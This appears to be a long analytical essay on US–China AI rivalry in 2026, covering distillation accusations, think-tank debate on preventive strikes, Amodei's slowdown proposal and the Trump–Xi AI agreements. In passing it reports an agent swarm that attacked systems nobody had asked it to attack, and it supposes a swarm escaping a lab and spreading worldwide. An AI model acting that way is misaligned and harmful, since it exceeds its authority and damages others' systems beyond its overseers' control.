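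If the accusation was right, China's position depended on continued access to American models. Suppose a Chinese company needs three months to match an American model it can query freely and nine months to match one it can't. Its lag would grow from three months to nine if American companies stopped the copying. If the company's own researchers did most of the work, cutting off access would make much less difference.

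Analysts in Washington disagreed about this. *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank CNAS's work on China, describes distillation as a way around the compute shortage caused by export controls, one that brings gains "at an otherwise impossible speed and scale". Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center told DW that K3's progress was largely due to the talent, infrastructure and money behind it, but she also compared distilled models to pupils taught to the test, whose high scores may overstate what they have learned.

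The test results make it hard to believe that copying explains everything. A model trained only to imitate another will rarely surpass it, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on some tests. According to Zhou's figures, GLM-5.3 also beat Mythos 5 on one security test, and Zhipu could not easily have copied Mythos 5, because only approved organisations had access to it. But these are individual tests, and a company can train a model specifically for one, so the results don't settle the argument.

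The dispute over chips is similar. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought K3 proved that chip restrictions had failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier. Pukar Hamal, who runs an American AI security company, told Axios that China still lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to compete at the frontier. Both could be right, because a company with limited compute can produce one excellent model by concentrating on it, and then struggle to run enough experiments for the next one or to serve millions of customers. K3's fall to ninth place within two months fits that explanation, though two months is a short time to judge by.

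### Threats of bans and sanctions

Bessent talked of sanctions over stolen intellectual property, and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. China's Commerce Ministry denied the theft, and Beijing called both threats "technological bullying". On 24 August, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused American officials of inventing facts about Chinese technology companies on social media. He called their remarks naked bullying and "unilateral coercion", according to the Chinese portal China.com.

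A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce because nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded. Cai expected less formal measures, which could include putting Chinese developers on the government's trade blacklist, stopping American cloud companies from hosting their models, or issuing enough security warnings to make customers nervous. In early September, CNAS still listed how to treat Chinese open models among the decisions Washington had yet to make.

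American companies also disagreed with one another. According to a list of headlines from the Hoover Institution, The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 July that top AI executives were warning about Chinese models, and MIT Technology Review described Trump's AI world as being at war with itself. Anthropic and OpenAI, both reportedly preparing to go public, had an obvious interest in keeping out rivals that charged a tenth of the price. Microsoft, which could earn money by hosting the models, was considering how to offer them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that a ban would give America little advantage and that the country should fix its own infrastructure instead.

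Bessent and the White House still claimed that America was ahead. Trump sounded less certain when he worried aloud about coming second to China, but he was arguing against restrictions on American companies, and the threat of defeat helped his case. None of them said that China had overtaken America or was about to. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what’s going on".

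Some security analysts thought the size of the lead was the wrong thing to worry about. Daniel Remler of CNAS argued in *Red Lines* (2026) that Chinese AI was dangerous even if American AI stayed better, because the Chinese state could use it for hacking, censorship and espionage, and free models could spread dangerous abilities around the world. His argument supports defences and safety tests, which a government can pursue without believing it is about to lose a race. It creates less pressure for preventive action than a belief in imminent AGI does, because it implies no point after which acting would be too late.

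### What CNAS advised

Jacob Stokes, Remler's colleague at CNAS, considered a much more extreme situation in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August. He asked how AGI would affect the balance of power if it were imminent or already existed, but he did not predict that it would arrive soon.

Stokes agreed with much of what Mazarr had written about China. He considered four interpretations of Chinese AI policy and concluded that each was partly right. He wrote that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it was in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and might never be. He also argued that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

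He divided the future into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the verge of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

The logic of the commitment problem implies that the second phase should be the most dangerous, because the country that is behind can still prevent the shift in power but may soon be unable to. In the third phase, a strike could destroy the computers that run the AGI, but copies of the model might survive elsewhere. A government considering force would therefore want to use it early, when its evidence was weakest. Stokes warned that the phases might blur together if nobody could observe AGI arriving. That uncertainty could make a government hesitate, or strike because it feared that its chance had almost passed.

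The report's summary ends with nine recommendations. Several are uncontroversial, such as opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, and tracking the resources that AGI would need. In two more aggressive ones, Stokes wanted the government to run an exercise testing "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first. He acknowledged that it had been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technological secrets.

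Preparing to steal AGI may reduce the temptation to attack. If American spies could copy enough of the winner's technology, losing the race would matter less, and the government would have to be more certain of losing before a strike looked worthwhile. Theft also leaves the rival's model intact and can remain secret. But a rival that expected theft would lock down its laboratories, which would make its progress even harder to judge.

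### The dispute over strikes

Stokes discussed strikes as one option among diplomatic, espionage and cyber measures, including preventive strikes before China had AGI, but none of the nine recommendations calls for bombing. He argued for planning now because China might make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. At an online event on 3 September, he compared the task to the early nuclear age, when policymakers first had to learn how the weapons worked and then work out policy from that. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks the next day, and most of the later coverage relied on its story.

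His advice was a think tank's contingency planning, and there is no sign that the government adopted it. A Chinese article on the site 华侨网 attacked the proposal as utterly reckless but said that a think tank's report was not an American government decision. An AI-written entry in an OECD database of AI hazards was titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, although Stokes had not proposed strikes and had called them the most dangerous option.

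Wilkins quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" might infiltrate or hack the leader's AGI systems. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be America, but the four phases could apply with either country ahead, and a Chinese planner could read the same passage as describing what China might do to an American laboratory. The sabotage resembles the early steps of MAIM. Stokes treats it as fairly safe, which would be a dangerous assumption if the victim thought it justified large-scale retaliation.

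William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers over what data centres might do in the future. His objection is strongest against a strike made before China had AGI.

It is also doubtful that a strike would achieve much. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a forum post from July, models the delay by varying the share of a country's compute that an attacker destroys, whether the attacks continue, whether they also hit the factories that supply the chips, and whether the victim pools its remaining compute in one project. Pooling can greatly reduce the delay. Suppose a country's leading project uses 20 per cent of the national compute and a strike destroys half of everything. If the government gives the project all the surviving computers, it ends up with two and a half times as much compute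 as before. Even if the strike destroyed 90 per cent, the project could still have half its original compute, a loss that would take one year to make up if the country's compute doubled annually. Unless the attacker was willing to keep bombing, it would have risked nuclear war for that delay.

The fiercest Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times. He wrote on 4 September that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as the American mainland with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said he was speaking as a private citizen, that officials in neither country talked this way, and that he aimed to deter a war. But American commanders might not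 be able to tell that the missile was conventional before it landed.

Chinese officials seem to have left the report to commentators. The closest thing to an official answer came on 14 September, when the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about an American AI company's claim that Chinese AI threatened America. According to China.com, he said that spreading such threat narratives was in nobody's interest. In *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 noted the contradiction that the argument over bombing had broken out just as the two governments were preparing for talks on AI safety.

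### How Chinese commentators saw the same months

Cai gave the most careful Chinese analysis in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview published on 12 August. The interviewer introduced it by saying that American alarm had become "something close to panic". Cai, who was calmer, thought that more pressure on Chinese models might bring about what Washington feared most. Chinese companies had been competing on America's terms by trying to catch up with its closed models. New restrictions could push them to compete instead to lead a worldwide community of developers using open models.

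But she didn't think the pressure would automatically make China stronger. She expected higher costs at first, then a push to replace American technology, and a real leap in ability only after a long time, if at all. If Chinese companies merely duplicated each other's work or settled for poor substitutes, the gap could become permanent. She also noted that American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, although that figure leaves out Chinese government money. These points suggest that she wasn't only trying to reassure her readers.

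Zhou was more triumphant, writing that the gap at the frontier was still narrowing and that open models were challenging companies that depended on keeping theirs closed. He also reported a common view in the industry that electricity had replaced chips as the main limit on AI. That would favor China, which has been adding generating capacity very quickly, but Chinese developers had said in the spring that they were still short of good chips for training. His essay appeared on the eve of Xi's visit to America, when confidence was useful. Even so, neither he nor Cai wrote as if China had to take drastic action before it was too late.

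America had been denying technology to China for years, and the Chinese government had begun to do something similar in return. In August, some former investors in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, bought it back from Meta after Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the sale. Semafor described this as part of an attempt to build a firewall around Chinese AI. The Financial Times had reported in July that Beijing was consulting companies about how to stop Western buyers from acquiring advanced technology and promising start-ups.

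The Manus order suggests officials believed Chinese companies had something worth protecting. It may also show that they worried about losing talent to richer American companies. Either way, it was a long-term measure, because keeping one start-up in Chinese hands would do very little to change who had the best model within the next year. The order also conflicts with the case for open models. If Beijing later restricts the release of its strongest models, as it restricted the sale of Manus, Cai's worldwide community of developers will have less to build on.

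### A threatened leader and a confident follower

In May 2025 a questioner at a CNAS event asked why the American lead had not already destabilised relations with China, and said that in Xi's place he would find that lead "nearly intolerable". One answer, in an article from the American Enterprise Institute, was that Chinese policymakers were thinking much more about using AI than about AGI. By the summer of 2026 it made sense to ask instead whether America would tolerate losing its lead.

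Fearon's model gives reason to worry more about the leader here, because waiting helps a follower that expects to catch up and hurts a leader that expects to be caught. Burdette and Demelash also saw more danger from a state guarding an AGI monopoly. Hu reached a similar conclusion from a very different starting point, arguing that as America's technological and economic lead shrank, its hardliners would come to rely on military force as their last remaining advantage.

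However, being overtaken is usually a smaller loss than being dominated. If K3 had brought China level, America would have lost an advantage but kept its chips, researchers and nuclear weapons. Falling from slightly ahead to slightly behind is probably too small a loss to make war worthwhile. The danger of war grows if American leaders also believe that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently, because even falling slightly behind could then seem decisive. Stokes, who did more than anyone that summer to get strikes discussed, explicitly rejected that belief.

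The country in the lead also has more options short of force. America could still tighten chip controls, punish distillation, blacklist companies or withhold its best models, and its officials turned to these measures first. These steps could worsen relations, and they gave China more reason to expect hostility. But a government has less reason to risk war while it still has several untried ways to protect its lead.

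As the country that is behind, China could lose its confidence quickly. Chinese commentators felt that time was on their side in August partly because K3 had done so well in July, but by mid-September eight models ranked above it. China had also been worried about Mythos throughout these months. If an American laboratory made a sudden advance that Chinese companies could not copy, China would become the side that expected to lose by waiting, and its leaders would have fewer peaceful ways to respond than Washington had in the summer of 2026.

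## September 2026: both governments reject a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. By the end of 14 September, Donald Trump and China's Foreign Ministry had both dismissed the idea. A government that expects a rival to overpower it within a year or two should welcome anything that delays the rival, so China's response suggests that it did not fear imminent defeat. America's response suggests that it did not think it had much of a lead to give up, since a government sure of a long lead could sacrifice some of it for safety.

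Neither conclusion is reliable, however. A government may reject a slowdown because it sees no danger in AI, even if it is far ahead, or because it distrusts the offer, even if it is far behind. Amodei gave China plenty of reason for distrust, because he wanted American companies to slow down by agreement and China to slow down for lack of chips.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire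 internet within six to 12 months.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Training would continue throughout. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk, and that America could gain this time without losing its lead.

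Amodei wanted to protect America's lead with measures against China. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and on distillation. He wrote that these measures, done well, would slow China enough to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). He expected AI to matter most to geopolitics in those years.

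The plan needed these controls because America could lose its lead if only its own companies slowed down. Suppose, for illustration, that American models are eight months ahead and American companies work at half speed for two years. They make 12 months' worth of progress and gain an extra year for safety research. If China keeps going at full speed, it makes 24 months' worth and ends up four months ahead. To keep its eight-month lead, America would have to hold China to half speed too, and to widen the lead it would have to slow China even more.

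The example may exaggerate how much America would lose, because companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. Martin Chorzempa, one of a dozen specialists interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. To take the lead, they would have to do more of the research themselves, but Kimi K3's results in July suggested that they could already do much of it.

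Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. That doesn't explain why Anthropic's competitors supported the essay, although all of them would gain from tighter limits on cheap Chinese models.

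The public claim by Amodei, the head of a leading American company, that recursive self-improvement was starting also bears on the risk of conflict. Such a process could be the threshold that upsets Mazarr's calm forecast, and supporters of MAIM treat its start as the warning sign for rivals to act. China's known response was to criticise Amodei. Chinese officials may have thought he was exaggerating or that the process would be slow, but his announcement alone did not cause the alarm that MAIM's supporters would expect.

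### Washington: "whoever wins AI wins"

Trump answered on 13 September that "we're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). That month he also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

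House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same Sunday that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails to stop it running out of control, but said that losing America's edge over China would be a "national security threat". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported these remarks. On Tuesday Johnson went further, saying that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they created but considered it important to stay ahead of China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

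Johnson's position is better evidence of worry about the lead than Trump's. Trump said the predicted disasters would not happen, so he would have had no reason to slow down even with a ten-year lead. Johnson saw some danger and still thought stopping was too risky for America, which implies that he considered the lead small enough to lose. Both men also had political reasons to talk about China, since rejecting regulation is easier to justify by national security than by company profits.

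Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Thompson often heard people concerned about AI safety argue more bluntly that America could not slow down unless China did, and that China would not. That argument depends on a prediction about China, and Thompson says many who made it first admitted that they were not China experts.

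The most worrying American belief that month was Bessent's reported view that it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, relayed the remark to Thompson and described the reasoning behind it, that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. This account is second-hand, and some of the reasoning may be Sheehan's own. Sheehan agreed that the two countries were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubted that superintelligence would bring such dominance and said that nuclear security specialists found the idea very hard to accept.

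If Bessent does hold this view, he believes that a loss would be total and permanent, which is the part of the theory that makes preventive action attractive. Trump's remark that the winner of AI simply wins suggests a similar belief. Bessent could stay calm because he also thought America was ahead, as Biden's officials had. Both men's calm therefore depended on their confidence in the American lead, and Kimi K3 had shown that this lead could look much smaller within a few days.

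### Beijing: which criticisms were official

On 14 September, when asked about Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, which would be in nobody's interest. He did not say whether China would consider a slowdown under other conditions.

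The harsher phrase "Cold War playbook" came from the Global Times, a state-owned newspaper that often writes more aggressively than diplomats speak. In an editorial on Sunday, it accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI, preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global governance. The newspaper's editorials show what the authorities will allow and perhaps what they want foreigners to hear, but they don't commit the government to anything.

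Stan also reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. But the ministry was probably referring to a joint accusation by the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's cybersecurity agency that Chinese developers were engaged in "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry's spokesperson responded to that accusation on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay, according to People's Daily Online's *中国AI企業による米国AIモデル「蒸留」に関する米側のサイバーセキュリティ勧告に商務部がコメント* (2026). ABC News reports that, in response to the agencies' accusation, the ministry called the American claims groundless and accused America of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

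The difference matters for judging how angry Beijing was about the slowdown itself. Its trade officials were arguing with the American government over copied models, while its diplomats gave a short and rather general answer about Amodei. The Foreign Ministry had good reason to be restrained, because Xi was due in Washington ten days later.

### Was the slowdown a way to contain China?

Several Chinese experts argued in the Global Times that the American dispute was not real, because the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who wanted to keep racing both meant to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies which find it harder to stay ahead naturally want everyone else to slow down, but predicted that none of them would do so. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet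 given them an overwhelming edge.

People's Daily Online republished a related article in which Xiang Ligang, another telecoms analyst, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation while also wanting to cut China off from chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper, fast-improving Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, and that this raises its value to investors.

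The experts were right about the measures aimed at China. Amodei said he wanted to widen the American lead, and the half-speed example shows that his plan could have preserved that lead only by slowing China too. In May, Anthropic had also proposed locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's essay gave Xin Qiang of Fudan University reason to warn, in Chen's report, against using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages.

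The rest of their argument is weaker. Amodei asked American companies to accept inspection and limits on their own progress, and Anthropic volunteered for inspection before anyone else had agreed. Embedded evaluators would also make it harder for a company to do what Ma predicted and continue at full speed while others slowed down. The American government's behaviour doesn't fit a shared plan of containment either, since Trump had agreed nine months earlier to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. If a slowdown would have contained China as well as racing did, Trump and Johnson would have had less reason to reject it.

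Whatever Amodei's motives were, his plan could make a frightened Chinese government more frightened. Beijing would learn that an influential American wanted to push China further behind during the most important years, and to discuss a worldwide slowdown from the stronger position this gave America. That would make the commitment problem worse. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society raised a practical objection in comments to ABC News. If America wanted China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

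China's refusal is weak evidence that it felt secure. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regarded AI as a core part of its sovereignty. A government could take that view whether it expected to win or lose the AI competition.

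A narrow fear of hacking could also have led China to refuse. Chinese officials had worried since the spring about American models that could find weaknesses in Chinese systems, and on 1 September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. A slowdown might have delayed the next such model, but American companies would have kept the ones they already had, while tighter chip controls made it harder for China to build an equivalent. An official who wanted China to have its own Mythos, as Zhou Hongyi did, would have had reason to reject those terms.

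### What the minister of state security feared

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's warning, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning about AI, the article in which he named Mythos as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter article for the think tank SCSP, Lee (2026) calls Chen's six categories of risk an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security services.

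Chen put political security first. By Lee's account, he feared that China's enemies would use deepfakes and networks of bots to turn people against one another, which he called "public-opinion warfare". Even one believable fake of a top leader might cause unrest. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that his second concern was hacking that made it easier to steal sensitive and personal information, and that he did not mention human extinction. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, summarised the essay as a warning about China's political, economic and social stability.

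None of the three lists falling behind America as a danger in its own right. Chen came closest when he warned about Mythos and when he proposed building up China's own technology as a remedy. He also wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and better monitoring of risks. He did not propose slowing down. Channing Lee, who wrote the SCSP article, concludes that Chen saw security as the political condition for developing and using AI at all.

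Chen's ranking partly reflects his job. His ministry handles both foreign espionage and political policing at home, so it would be surprising if he had put economic competition first. Lee contrasts Chen's ministry and the internet regulator, which mainly want control, with the planning and industry ministries, which mainly want China to adopt AI quickly. A planning or industry minister might have worried more about adopting AI too late. But all of these agencies answer to the same Party leaders, and the authorities chose to publish Chen's list less than two weeks before Xi's trip.

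Lee's distinction also explains why Amodei's warning had so little effect in Beijing. Americans were arguing about whether to trade speed for safety, while Chinese officials were more concerned with speed and control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a runaway AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. That might work against a system in a Chinese data centre, but it would be much less useful against the danger Amodei described, a swarm that had started in California and spread around the world.

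Some Chinese institutions took that danger seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and the internet regulator's latest safety framework covered loss of control and the use of AI to make biological weapons. But Lee judged that the people concerned with such risks had far less authority than the security and industry ministries. She also found little in the Chinese military's public doctrine to suggest that officers would argue for restraint.

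In an essay quoted by Thompson, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Each view fits its country's strengths, which are factories in China and chips in America. A Chinese official who expects slow progress has little reason to fear defeat next year, or to concede much in exchange for an American pause.

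There were signs of change, though. Chorzempa considered himself an outlier in thinking that Chinese companies took AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believed. Thompson also cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appeared devoted to building AGI. His private remarks to investors are somewhat better evidence of his aims than a public interview would be, although he still had a reason to impress his audience.

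### The Washington summit

Before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said that this was China's position too. China did reject a slowdown, but it was unhappy with American chip controls and with American companies writing the rules. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) described Beijing's aim as an equal say when countries set AI standards.

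The White House announced two agreements on AI at the end of the visit. The governments would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The names are misleading because, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue could therefore cover any sort of AI, and its name is not evidence that either leader expected machines far more capable than people.

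The wording of both agreements comes from the White House, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment. During the visit, Xi reportedly spoke in more general terms, calling for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and saying that AI "must be kept under human control". Lee asks whose control he meant, since in China it could be the Party's. Xi sounded more cautious than Trump, but there is no report that he asked America to slow down. After the summit, Trump said he still intended to outpace China.

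The rest of the summit was mostly ordinary business. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, the two governments promised better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and an American zoo was to receive two pandas. Leaders can discuss trade while worrying about a more serious threat, but one who expected the other country to gain decisive power within months would probably have made stopping it the main purpose of the summit. Nothing made public suggests that either leader did.

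### Refusing restraint but agreeing to talk

Lee notes the apparent paradox that an American president sided with Beijing against restraint while both governments agreed to manage AI risks together. She attributes it to differences between the two countries' debates. Another, simpler explanation is that slowing down would have required each government to give up something it valued and to trust the other, or at least to inspect it. They could set up a dialogue and a communication channel while giving up almost nothing, and without deciding who was ahead.

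Agreeing to talk required little of either government, so the agreements are weak evidence of what either leader believed. A government that expected a long competition would want to reduce accidents, but one that was secretly afraid might also agree to talks, to gain time or find out what its rival was doing. Stronger evidence would be an agreement that gave the other side something useful, such as access to test results or a limit on a particular kind of training. The September agreements included nothing of the kind. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

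The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory, as in the case that alarmed Amodei, and broke into Chinese power companies. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might assume the American government had ordered it. The Americans could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened and which machines to block. But they would give the same explanation if the attack were deliberate. To be believed, they would have to hand over technical evidence that a government conducting sabotage would want to hide, and companies might object to sharing it.

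A channel like this helps with misunderstandings, such as when American and Chinese defence officials each suspected the other of putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. It does much less about the commitment problem. If American companies really were starting to use AI to build better AI, and China came to believe that this would soon put it permanently behind, an honest explanation from Washington would only confirm China's fear.

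## October to December 2026: talks continue while controls tighten

In the last three months of 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again, and China drafted export controls on its own AI technology while the United States kept up its pressure over chips and distillation. In November, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Six days earlier, a group of American forecasters had concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models changed much less.

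### Six months ahead, or neck and neck

On 5 October Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience that America still had a "material lead" of about six months at the frontier. Ylli Bajraktari, the head of the think tank SCSP, agreed that the best models were American but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Sullivan's figure was close to earlier ones, most of which were between six and nine months, though The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) presents the lead as shrinking.

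The talk of an American lead of only weeks, which Kimi K3 had prompted in July, did not last. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis put two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of its index. Later that month Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, a gap at the upper end of the usual range of estimates.

Sullivan credited the lead largely to chips. He said China made about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to chips abroad brought its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If both figures measure the same thing, about nine-tenths of China's usable supply depends on routes that Washington wants to close. The 40 per cent looks high beside Colin Kahl's figures from January, in which Chinese companies had about a seventh as much computing power as American ones. But if even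 half of China's supply came through these routes, a successful crackdown could widen the gap faster than Chinese factories could replace the lost chips. Chinese leaders might then expect China's position to decline because of American policy, regardless of what American researchers discovered.

### Results from models nobody else can use

These estimates compare publicly available models. During the autumn, American companies also published results from unreleased models. On 5 October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams used a proof found by an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. On 4 December, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

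The results show that the American frontier was ahead of the public rankings, but not by how many months. Some of the difference may come from compute. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, by running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Live Science. One agent would have needed about a century. A Chinese company with an equally good model but far fewer chips could not have done the same, so the proofs partly reflect a lead in compute that analysts already knew about.

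Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, as Alex Stamos warned in June. But several told Nathan Lambert that they released models to get noticed and win customers, which gives them less reason to hold back their best work. The true gap is therefore probably larger than six months, though nobody outside the laboratories can say how much larger.

Anthropic's cryptography papers of 30 November bear more directly on security. An internal Claude model had studied lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. It found a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems and evidence that some other lattice systems are secure. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break the American standards. Because Anthropic published the work, Chinese cryptographers could read it as soon as American cryptographers outside the company could.

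Unpublished discoveries would worry a rival more. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had said Anthropic's papers were separate from other, secret findings about encryption already in use. Those findings led American officials to urge a faster switch to new methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A government that could read its rival's messages would have good reason to hide it, so a short lead in this field could matter a great deal, and outsiders might be unable to measure it.

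Some Chinese experts had a reason to find the American results less alarming. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that American spending on AI had not made industries outside the technology sector more productive. He also thought generative models were still confined to explicit, highly repetitive tasks. The autumn's mathematical results disprove that second claim, because solving a famous open problem is not a repetitive task, but they don't address his point about productivity. People who judge the competition by how widely AI spreads through the economy can accept that American models are brilliant and still think China is doing well.

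### Washington accepts guardrails, with a condition

Trump became more willing to talk about the risks of AI during the autumn. In mid-September he had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". ChinaTechNews reports that on 29 September the White House announced a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China.

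The task force's name only reflects Trump's recent order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. The choice of Clayton, an intelligence chief, to lead the task force could be a step towards the better intelligence on Chinese progress that Mazarr recommended, or towards the contingency planning that Jacob Stokes wanted. It could also just mean that Trump trusted Clayton.

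Trump's condition for accepting guardrails was only that the United States not fall far behind, which fits Mazarr's description of American confidence. A president who thought that whoever won AI would win everything would object to falling even slightly behind. But Trump made this remark in passing, and in September he had said that "whoever wins AI wins". He may not have considered how the two statements fit together.

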